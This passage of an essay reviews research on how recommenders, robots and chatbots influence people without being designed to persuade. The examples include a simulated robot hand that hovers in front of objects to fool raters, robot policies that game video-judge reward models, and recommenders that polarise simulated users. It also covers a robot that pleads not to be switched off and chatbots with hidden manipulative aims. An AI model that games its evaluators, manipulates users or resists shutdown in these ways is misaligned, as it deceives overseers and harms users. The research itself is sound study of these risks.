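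Replies may be part of the reason. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did so less well, presumably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who answers a post they detest may therefore get more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and their data on individual behaviour covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people.

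### When it pays to change the user

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its users' habits. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that it can also do so by making its users more predictable. It might shift their interests or drive away the people whose clicks are hardest to predict.

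A recommender trained only on the immediate click should not learn to do either. Krueger and colleagues would call the incentive hidden, meaning that it is still present but the system behaves as if it were not. They show that an apparently harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

In one study of population-based training, several copies of a system learn side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly adjusts the new copies' training settings. Each copy still learns only from immediate results, but one that happens to have made its users more predictable will score better at the end of the interval, so the procedure copies it. Selection therefore favours a long-term effect that none of the copies was trained to pursue.

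Krueger and colleagues first used a deliberately simple task to test whether a system would learn to make its future predictions easier by influencing what it had to predict. The system had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next turn. Systems given ordinary training did not learn this trick, while those given population-based training often did. The researchers then simulated a news recommender, and population-based training made the simulated users' interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. Because the simulation was built to allow drift, the result shows only how much the training method increased it.

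A company could produce the same kind of selection without a special algorithm. If engineers run several versions of a feed for three months and keep the one with the most watch time, they select for whatever effects that version had on its users over those months, even if they trained every version on immediate clicks. This extrapolates from a toy model, but it suggests that we need to ask how engineers choose between versions as well as how far ahead the algorithm optimises.

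Some recommender systems learn to maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "user tampering" for the case where such a system changes people's opinions to make later clicks easier to get. The paper's causal diagram includes the opinions that a user's clicks do not reveal. For example, two students may click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but they will respond differently to an article on national politics, and what the system shows them next may change what they care about.

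In a simulation with political content, Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each choice will eventually bring. The system consistently learned to polarise simulated users early on and then recommended content that suited their new opinions. This looks like functional intent, because polarising users would have brought no benefit if their opinions could not change. But the researchers designed the simulated users to be open to polarisation, and real users might resist it, or grow bored and leave.

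Users' interests can also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. To account for this, an earlier paper on induced preference shifts by Micah Carroll and others, summarised by Carroll and colleagues, tries to estimate how people's preferences would have developed without a recommender and compares the actual shift with that estimate. Its tests also relied on simulated users. The remaining evidence of this kind is theoretical, such as the model in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). These studies show that a recommender could learn to change its users, but not that any deployed recommender has done so.

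### Experiments on real feeds

The largest early experiments with real users mostly found that the ranking of a feed did not affect people's attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that showed users fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarisation.

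Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching off a feed algorithm might not undo its earlier effects (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could also observe the effects of switching the algorithm on.

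Among these earlier users of the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. The users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no similar effect, even though that comparison involved about three times as many people and so should have detected a smaller change.

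The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal ones and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching back does not remove them. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which users have to choose, and people who choose it may react differently to the same posts. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

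Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Other experiments have changed it by re-ranking posts according to their content. In an experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2025, a browser extension moved hostile political posts down in users' X feeds. After ten days, the gap between users' feelings about the two parties had narrowed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer".

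Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried a similar approach on a larger scale. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants saw either the normal rankings or one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts showing curiosity and compassion, or one that added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings by 1.5 degrees, equivalent to about two and a half years of the long-run increase in the US. The effect on the overall index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence did not measurably change.

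An effect this small could be a false positive, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive. But all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to Piccardi's. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the same change might have a larger effect if a platform made it everywhere. Posters might also write differently if the ranking stopped rewarding outrage, but experiments on scattered individuals cannot measure this.

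The null and positive results are compatible. Removing an algorithm that people have used for years, introducing it to people who had avoided it, and re-ranking posts by their hostility are different interventions, and opinions on current events are probably easier to change than feelings about a party. Together, the results suggest that feed ranking has small average effects on political attitudes over weeks or months. This only weakly supports the idea that recommenders substantially change their users, though a small average can hide larger effects on a few people.

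Four of the five alternatives in the experiment by Stray and colleagues were designed to reduce polarisation. Strictly speaking, these are optimised persuasion, since the researchers selected them to change how people feel about their opponents. The ordinary feeds, which Milli and colleagues found to be angrier than their users wished, may have had no such aim, so a feed can apparently make people angrier without being intended to influence them.

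### When the company knows

When an engineer who has never heard of position bias sorts a feed by clicks, the resulting gaming is clearly unintended. The effect is harder to call unintended once the company has learned about it. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven content-ranking platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about posts and use these predictions in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to stay. So the industry knows that engagement is an imperfect proxy and has a partial correction, but engagement still dominates. One reason is that survey answers are scarce compared with clicks. Another is that advertising rewards companies for the time people spend on their platforms.

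Knowing about an effect is different from aiming at it. Suppose a company finds that its feed makes people angry and keeps the feed because people also watch more. If the anger is only a by-product, the company is to blame for it but did not aim at it. If the company has found that people watch more *because* they are angry, anger is the means to its revenue. Keeping the feed for that reason amounts to selecting a system for how it changes people's behaviour, which is optimised persuasion even if nobody at the company cares what its users believe.

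One way to distinguish these cases is to see what a company does when a less harmful ranking would not reduce its revenue. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A company that saw an increase like this in its own tests and still chose the more divisive feed could hardly blame its business model. But it might have other reasons, since participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives, especially those that added news or challenged political stereotypes.

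It is harder to tell whether the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X was deliberate. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets replies could produce such a tilt without instructions, and so could an owner who wanted one. Elon Musk owned the platform at the time of the study and publicly endorsed Trump a year later, but an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. The company's records of which rankings it tested, and why it chose one over the others, would be better evidence of its aim than the posts in the feed.

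## How do robots mislead the people who judge them?

Almost anyone with a clear view can see whether a robot has picked up a cup, but the people who train robots often watch through a camera that shows only part of the scene. A robot can learn to exploit the gaps in that view. People who meet the robot later have to guess what it can do from how it looks and moves, and its looks can mislead them even if training played no part.

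### The hand that seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. This was an early form of the RLHF that developers later used on chatbots. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

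Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. According to the retelling in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. From there, a hand in front of a ball can look almost the same as a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

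The robot could learn this without knowing about cameras or raters. It began by moving at random, so some clips would have happened to show the hand covering the object. If raters preferred those clips, the reward model would have scored similar ones highly. Covering an object is also much easier than controlling fingers well enough to lift it.

The robot learned something different once the raters could judge depth, which shows that this was approval-driven gaming rather than training to persuade. It doesn't establish whether the hand had functional intent. Testing that would have required moving the camera without retraining the robot and checking whether the hand moved into the new line of sight. The case is also a single anecdote, as OpenAI published an animation of the trick but no count of how often it fooled the raters.

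### When the rater sees only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in general when raters have an incomplete view. Let *s* stand for everything that happens during one attempt, and G(*s*) for its true return, meaning the total reward it deserves. The rater sees only the images that *s* produces and forms a belief about what happened. The return that the rater believes the robot achieved is

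G_obs(*s*) = the average of G(*s*′) over the events *s*′ that the rater thinks may lie behind those images

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Developers want a policy with a high J(π), which is the average of G(*s*) over the attempts that the policy produces. But standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If the same events always produce the same images, then even with unlimited comparisons it favours the policy with the highest

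J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(*s*)]

The rater can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error of an attempt is max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*)), and the underestimation error is max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*)). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two faults, which they measure against the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the rater overrates it more.
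- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error but a lower J. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

They proved that when no policy both is the best and looks the best, the one that looks best must have at least one of these faults.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for holding a cup and none for failing. When it tries to grasp the cup, it succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise knocks the cup over in plain view. On camera, a successful grasp looks the same as a hand hovering in front of the cup. The robot can also grasp the cup and then turn to show it from the side, which removes all doubt but takes extra time, which loses it 2 points. A trusting rater takes every image of a hand in front of the cup for a real grasp, while a wary rater thinks half of them are fake.

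| Policy | True value, J | J_obs, trusting rater | J_obs, wary rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hover in front of it | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Grasp it, then turn to show it | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

From the trusting rater's feedback, the robot learns to hover, because hovering never knocks the cup over. This fake grasp is an example of deceptive inflation. From the wary rater's feedback, the robot learns to turn and show the cup, which is overjustification because it lowers the real value by 1.6 points. The wary rater marks down both real and fake grasps because they look alike, so hovering still scores 5 and a real grasp 4.

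A rater who knew exactly how often the robot hovered, and who reasoned perfectly, would rate it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct account of what the rater sees and believes. In their tests, a software assistant installed programs while a simulated rater read only the log, so the assistant could gain by hiding error messages. The corrected version found the best policy in three of the four settings where ordinary RLHF failed, once by luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices revealed only the average value of outcomes that looked alike, so the algorithm could not tell them apart.

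Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by the rater's errors, not by the system's motives. The hovering hand would therefore count as deceptive even if the system controlling it had no representation of a rater.

### When a model watches the video

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge videos of robots. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what a robot arm learns from such a judge. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Robometer, a reward model for robot videos, scored each attempt from eight frames and the written instruction. For comparison, the researchers also trained the arm on the simulator's record of whether the correct drawer had been opened. They then tested the trained policies on a real arm.

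| Training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The arm that learned from Robometer got better at the task but also opened the wrong drawer more often. Before training, successful attempts scored 0.64 on average, and those that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most achieved little. Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy explains why both outcomes became more common. Gentle optimisation makes a kind of output more common if it scores above the average. Both kinds of drawer-opening did, so they replaced attempts that had achieved little.

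Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54 per cent of the time. But it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, and the success rate also rose. The video fooled a model, not a person, but a developer who relied on these two common checks would have approved the robot.

Luo and colleagues tested their explanation in two ways. For a second task, stacking a particular cube, they predicted before training which of three arrangements would go wrong. There, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent, while in the other two arrangements it fell to zero. They also changed the reward by putting every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place before Robometer scored the images. With this reward, the arm opened the wrong drawer hardly more often than before training, which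 is good evidence that rewarding the arm for moving the wrong object had caused the problem.

Other video judges make mistakes like those of the raters in 2017. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that when a robot's gripper had touched nothing, models often described it as making contact and trying to grasp an object. Google's Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time. In *RoboReward* (2026), a Google model designed for robotics gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a judge that gave high scores to clips in which the scene had barely changed. Judges also underrated some successes. Those in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* often classed successful attempts as failed grasps, and the Google model in *RoboReward* gave only two points out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer.

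A robot can learn to exploit a judge's error only if it comes across that error during training. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, with a general-purpose model as the judge. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a robot went through the motions of opening a microwave without opening it. A learned reward can give partial credit for such an attempt, and the robot may then learn only the motions.

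It remains unclear how common this is, or how far a robot can be trained before a learned judge's scores stop reflecting how well the robot does the task. *No Free Checker*, a survey published in September 2026, describes the second question as "largely undeveloped". *CriticHack*, from the following month, answers it for two tasks and a few judges.

Even a person with a full view may reward qualities other than success. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators compared two robot policies on the same task. They scored how much of it each one completed, then said which they preferred. Their preferences disagreed with their scores in 11 per cent of comparisons. In one case both robots succeeded, but the evaluator noted that one had moved more sluggishly. Speed is an advantage in a robot, so this preference was reasonable. But brisk movement can also make a robot look more competent than it is, and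 training on such preferences would encourage it whether or not it reflected competence.

### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to find out whether people would trust a robot they had seen fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

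The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red and pointing with its white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. The institute reports 42 volunteers, apparently because it includes those in smaller follow-up trials. In one of those trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

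The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But the volunteers might have followed an illuminated arrow too, so the result doesn't show how much it mattered that the guide was a robot. Some may have guessed that the smoke was part of the study. The sample was also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, a group of 13 would still all follow it about 5 per cent of the time.

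The evacuation robot's label and lights encouraged people to follow it. This was an effect of its design, since nothing rewarded the robot for being followed. Its designers wanted people to follow it, because an evacuation robot is useless otherwise. But people trusted it as if it were a reliable guide, even though its behaviour had already cast doubt on the competence its label implied.

Later evacuation research found that people tend to follow a crowd even when a robot directs them elsewhere, so the crowd's influence can outweigh the robot's apparent authority. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) describes mixed evidence on how a robot's performance affects trust. Some studies emphasize that trust changes with performance, while others find that people quickly come to trust automated systems too much.

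### "Please do not switch me off!"

A robot can also seem to have feelings. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) studied 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted, joked and mentioned its birthday with some participants, but stuck to the task with others. A researcher in another room chose its replies from a script.

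At the end of the session, an experimenter told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged 43 of them not to, saying it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who did switch it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one.

Horstmann and colleagues interpret the result through the "media equation", a theory by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines because, for most of human history, only people behaved in richly social ways. Some of the participants' reasons fit this theory. One left the robot on because it had said it did not want to be switched off, and another because they felt sorry for it.

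The robot's friendly manner, however, made no significant difference to whether people left it on. The researchers had expected the friendly robot to cause the most hesitation, but people hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded. The researchers suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed. The times in that group varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

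The plea may also have worked as a warning. Participants had just heard that the system was saving data, and some who left the robot on said they were afraid of doing something wrong. A study could test this with a robot that says, without emotion, "Saving is not complete." If as many people left that robot on, pity would explain little of the original result.

The researchers wrote the robot's plea not to be switched off to see whether it would change what people did. A manufacturer that added such a line to keep its robots running would be using optimised persuasion. If a robot's language model produced the same line after learning from stories in which robots fear being switched off, that would be closer to a design effect.

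### How reliable are social cues?

Giving a robot human traits does not reliably increase trust in it. *No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust* (2023) tested hexanal, a chemical in human sweat that earlier research had linked to trust between people. The chemical had no significant effect on trust in a robot, which is evidence that what works between people does not always work with machines. However, smell is an odd cue for a robot, and the result may not extend to speech or movement.

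Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes research at Drexel University in which a humanoid robot made mistakes in conversation. Gaze and gestures can lead people to expect a competent social partner, so a robot that uses them may disappoint people more when it fails. All the participants were young men, so the finding may not hold for others.

The experiments by Robinette and Horstmann are striking, but neither was large. *Overtrusting robots*, which draws on a 2020 workshop, found little research on what happens when people trust robots too much, and no shared framework for studying it. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, from 2024, reported that the size of the field's replication problem was still unknown. The evidence that people sometimes respond to robots socially is fairly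 good, but the percentages from any single experiment deserve less confidence.

### Is it deception if people know it is a machine?

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes robots by what they give a false impression of:

- External states: the robot misrepresents something in the world, for example by saying that a door is locked when it is open.
- Superficial states: the robot seems to have a feeling or ability that it lacks.
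- Hidden states: the robot conceals an ability that it has, such as recording.

Danaher doubts that a false show of feeling is usually deception. We judge whether other people are in pain by how they behave, and he argues that a robot that consistently behaved the same way would give us the same grounds for judging. He worries more about hidden abilities, because a robot that conceals them can betray the person who relies on it.

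In *We Need to Talk about Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), Amanda and Noel Sharkey disagree with Danaher about false shows of feeling. They argue that deception does not require intent. A maker may only want a care robot to be pleasant, but an old person may still come to believe that it understands and cares about them. The Sharkeys therefore ask what the illusion does to the person, which lets them include effects of design that an account based on intent would leave out. Danaher's argument also seems weaker for today's robots than for the consistent one he imagines. Nao expressed fear in a single scripted line, and nothing else it did depended on being afraid.

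In a 2024 study, Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people about Danaher's three kinds of case. In one story, a care robot falsely told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. In another, a robot complained of pain while moving furniture. In the last, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a visitor. People disapproved most of the filming and were most willing to accept the lie, which many thought spared the woman distress. This ranking fits Danaher's concern about hidden abilities, but each kind of deception appeared in only one story. People would also object to secret filming by an ordinary camera, so their disapproval may have had more to do with privacy than with deception by a robot.

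Another reply is that people knowingly treat a robot's feelings as make-believe. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argued in 2023 that people understand social robots as depictions of social beings, much as they understand puppets or characters in a play. An audience can weep at a character's death while knowing that the actor is alive. On this view, someone who spares a pleading robot may be playing along, or may feel real pity for a character they know to be fictional.

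Some of the experiments that Horstmann and colleagues review support the view that people knowingly go along with a robot's pretence. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, every participant gave what they took to be the maximum shock, compared with 40 per cent in the matching experiment with a human victim. They also felt uncomfortable and showed the robot compassion, as people do with fictional characters. Most participants in Horstmann and colleagues' own study switched the robot off despite its plea to be left on. This view is harder to apply to young children or people with dementia, who may not keep the pretence in mind. It may also fail for some adults who, like Weizenbaum's secretary, know how the machine works.

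Even if the reply is right about feelings, it doesn't cover false beliefs about ability. A person can know that a robot isn't afraid and still believe that it can find the way out of a burning building. People also can't play along with something they haven't noticed, such as a hidden camera or a hand that never touched the object.

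## Is the harm different when nothing was built to persuade?

A wrong answer about ibuprofen is equally bad for a patient's kidneys whether the chatbot learned it from training on leaflets, human ratings or sales. Any difference in harm must show up over many conversations, in how often people change their minds, in which direction, and whether they notice. A few experiments allow this comparison because they test a fairly ordinary chatbot alongside one set up to steer users.

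### How much does an agenda add?

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult GPT-4o about hypothetical decisions. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

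One version of the chatbot had instructions to give unbiased help. A second had a hidden aim, with 100 points for getting the user to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

People switched to a harmful option in 28.3 per cent of purchase decisions with the neutral chatbot, compared with 61.4 per cent when the chatbot had a hidden aim. For emotional problems the figures were 12.8 and 42.3 per cent. (The abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for purchases, but the effect size in the results, Cohen's *h* of 0.68, fits only 28.3 and 61.4.) The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates.

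This is a fair test of what a hidden aim adds, because all versions used the same model and had the same information about the user's personality. But it is a poor measure of the harm ordinary chatbots do. Nobody rated the options twice without talking to a chatbot, so some people may have changed their minds on their own, and the count includes people who swapped one harmful option for another. A chatbot instructed to serve the user may also behave better than one trained on thumbs-up clicks.

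In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they would actually receive, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, against the 20 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. Showing the sponsored books first therefore raised the share who chose one to about 7 percentage points above chance, and adding active persuasion raised it to about 41 points above chance.

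The researchers put those books first on purpose, but an accidental ordering would look the same to a reader. The neutral condition is therefore a good stand-in for the effect of position, though it leaves out flattery and slant.

The gap was smaller in an experiment on political opinion. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. A control group recorded their views without a chatbot. Participants placed themselves before and after on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Compared with the control group, a chatbot assigned the "not far enough" position moved people 0.96 points towards that position, and one assigned "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards that one. A chatbot with no assigned position moved them 0.37 points towards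 "not far enough".

The default model's effect was therefore about two-fifths of the larger effect and roughly equal to the smaller one. The researchers told the other chatbots to maintain a position if it was tenable, but did not tell them to persuade anyone. The experiment thus compares a default slant with an assigned one, and an instruction to persuade might have widened the gap. Similarly, GPT-4o's default history summaries had about half the effect of its deliberately liberal ones.

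### What persuasion training costs in accuracy

The largest experiments on persuasive chatbots did not include an ordinary chatbot for comparison. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models. All the models had instructions to persuade, including those labelled "base", which lacked only the extra training for persuasion. The results can therefore show what makes a model more persuasive when it is told to persuade, but not how its effect compares with that of an ordinary assistant.

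For the extra training, the researchers built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers also tried training models to imitate earlier conversations that had persuaded people.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
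|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open Llama models) | +2.3, from 7.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3, from 8.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and methods that increased the number of claims tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, a chatbot moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

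The false claims seem to be a by-product. When one model was told to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A persuader may therefore do two kinds of harm, by moving people towards its client's view and by leaving them with false beliefs.

The two versions of GPT-4o in the table complicate the distinction between persuaders and assistants. OpenAI has not published how it trained them, but was presumably trying to improve a general assistant. Even so, the update from one version to the other increased persuasion more than the researchers' purpose-built reward model did. Ordinary training can apparently make a model more persuasive and less accurate when someone later asks it to persuade.

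### Is a system without a target milder?

There is a good argument that unintended gaming does less damage because its errors point in different directions. A chatbot that sounds too sure will lead some patients to take a medicine they should avoid and others to refuse one they need, while a pharmacy's sales chatbot always pushes customers to buy. Sabour and colleagues' results fit this argument. When people made purchase decisions with a neutral AI system, they moved towards the good option in 31.7 per cent of cases, slightly more often than they moved towards a harmful one. When the system had a hidden aim, they moved towards the good option in only 5.3 per cent.

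A persuader can also change its approach to suit the situation. The version with a list of tactics used urgency and invented facts more often for purchases, and guilt more often for emotional problems. But tailoring arguments to the individual seems to matter less than people fear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model personal information about users added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

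The argument works better for design effects than for approval-driven gaming. A typeface is the same for every reader, but the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-up clicks learned to pick out the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful encouragement, even though nobody had told it to target anyone.

Errors don't always cancel out. The default GPT-4o in the feminism experiment moved people in one direction on average, and it had the strongest effect on those who started furthest from its position. If a million people had such a conversation with the default model, a campaign using the "not far enough" version would have to reach about 385,000 people to move opinion by the same total amount. Rival campaigns might also offset one another, but no popular chatbot would offset a slant that they all shared. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx,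 2026) found no significant overall differences in how six leading models changed people's views on policy.

This arithmetic shows how a small slant could matter, but few people discuss feminism with a chatbot for ten minutes. Nobody knows how long the default model's effect lasts. Even when GPT-4o was instructed to persuade, its effect had shrunk to 36 to 42 per cent of its original size after a month.

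Persuaders can reach just as many people when a company sells promotion inside a popular chatbot, and Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content. In these experiments, an agenda usually makes the harm from a single conversation at least twice as large. A default slant could do more harm across a whole population, but only if it is consistent and reaches far more people than the persuaders do.

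### Influence that nobody suspects

People sometimes notice when a chatbot is trying to persuade them. When people made purchase decisions with Sabour and colleagues' chatbots, 13.2 per cent of those using the version with a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. So did 28.9 per cent of those using the version with tactics, but nobody using the neutral version did.

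In the bookshop experiment, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias when the chatbot promoted books, and those who did could usually identify which books it favoured. Salvi and colleagues combined both measures into a detection score, which was 17.9 per cent for active persuasion and 3.6 per cent for placement alone. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered detection to 9.5 per cent, but it also cut the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent. A persuader therefore loses some influence by concealing its intent, a trade-off that a system with nothing to hide doesn't face.

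Suspicion can protect people from persuasion, at least a little. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk briefly with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Without a warning, people's agreement with their original belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. These people also wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer notice, about biases that AI companies try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less than this warning did.

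Other warnings have worked less well. A "Sponsored" label and an explicit warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance, and warnings about the slanted writing assistant had no effect on opinions. People seem to resist most when they think a source is against them. An unintended slant rarely gives them a reason to think so, and nobody can write a specific warning about it until someone has measured it.

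### When the harm raises the rating

Developers often rely on user ratings to find problems, but those ratings can hide unintended gaming. Frantzi and colleagues had another model label each conversation as sycophantic or not, and it labelled 98.2 per cent of conversations with the default chatbot as sycophantic. Across the experiment, people rated sycophantic conversations as more pleasant, more persuasive and closer to their own views, but sycophancy had no detectable link to how far their opinions moved.

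That null result is weaker than it looks, because so few conversations lacked sycophancy that the estimate is compatible with an effect as large as the default model's entire shift. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random. It is safer to conclude that people's ratings were a poor guide to how much the chatbot had influenced them. Hewitt and colleagues found much the same. Their participants rated the six models quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment, although the models had similar effects on their views.

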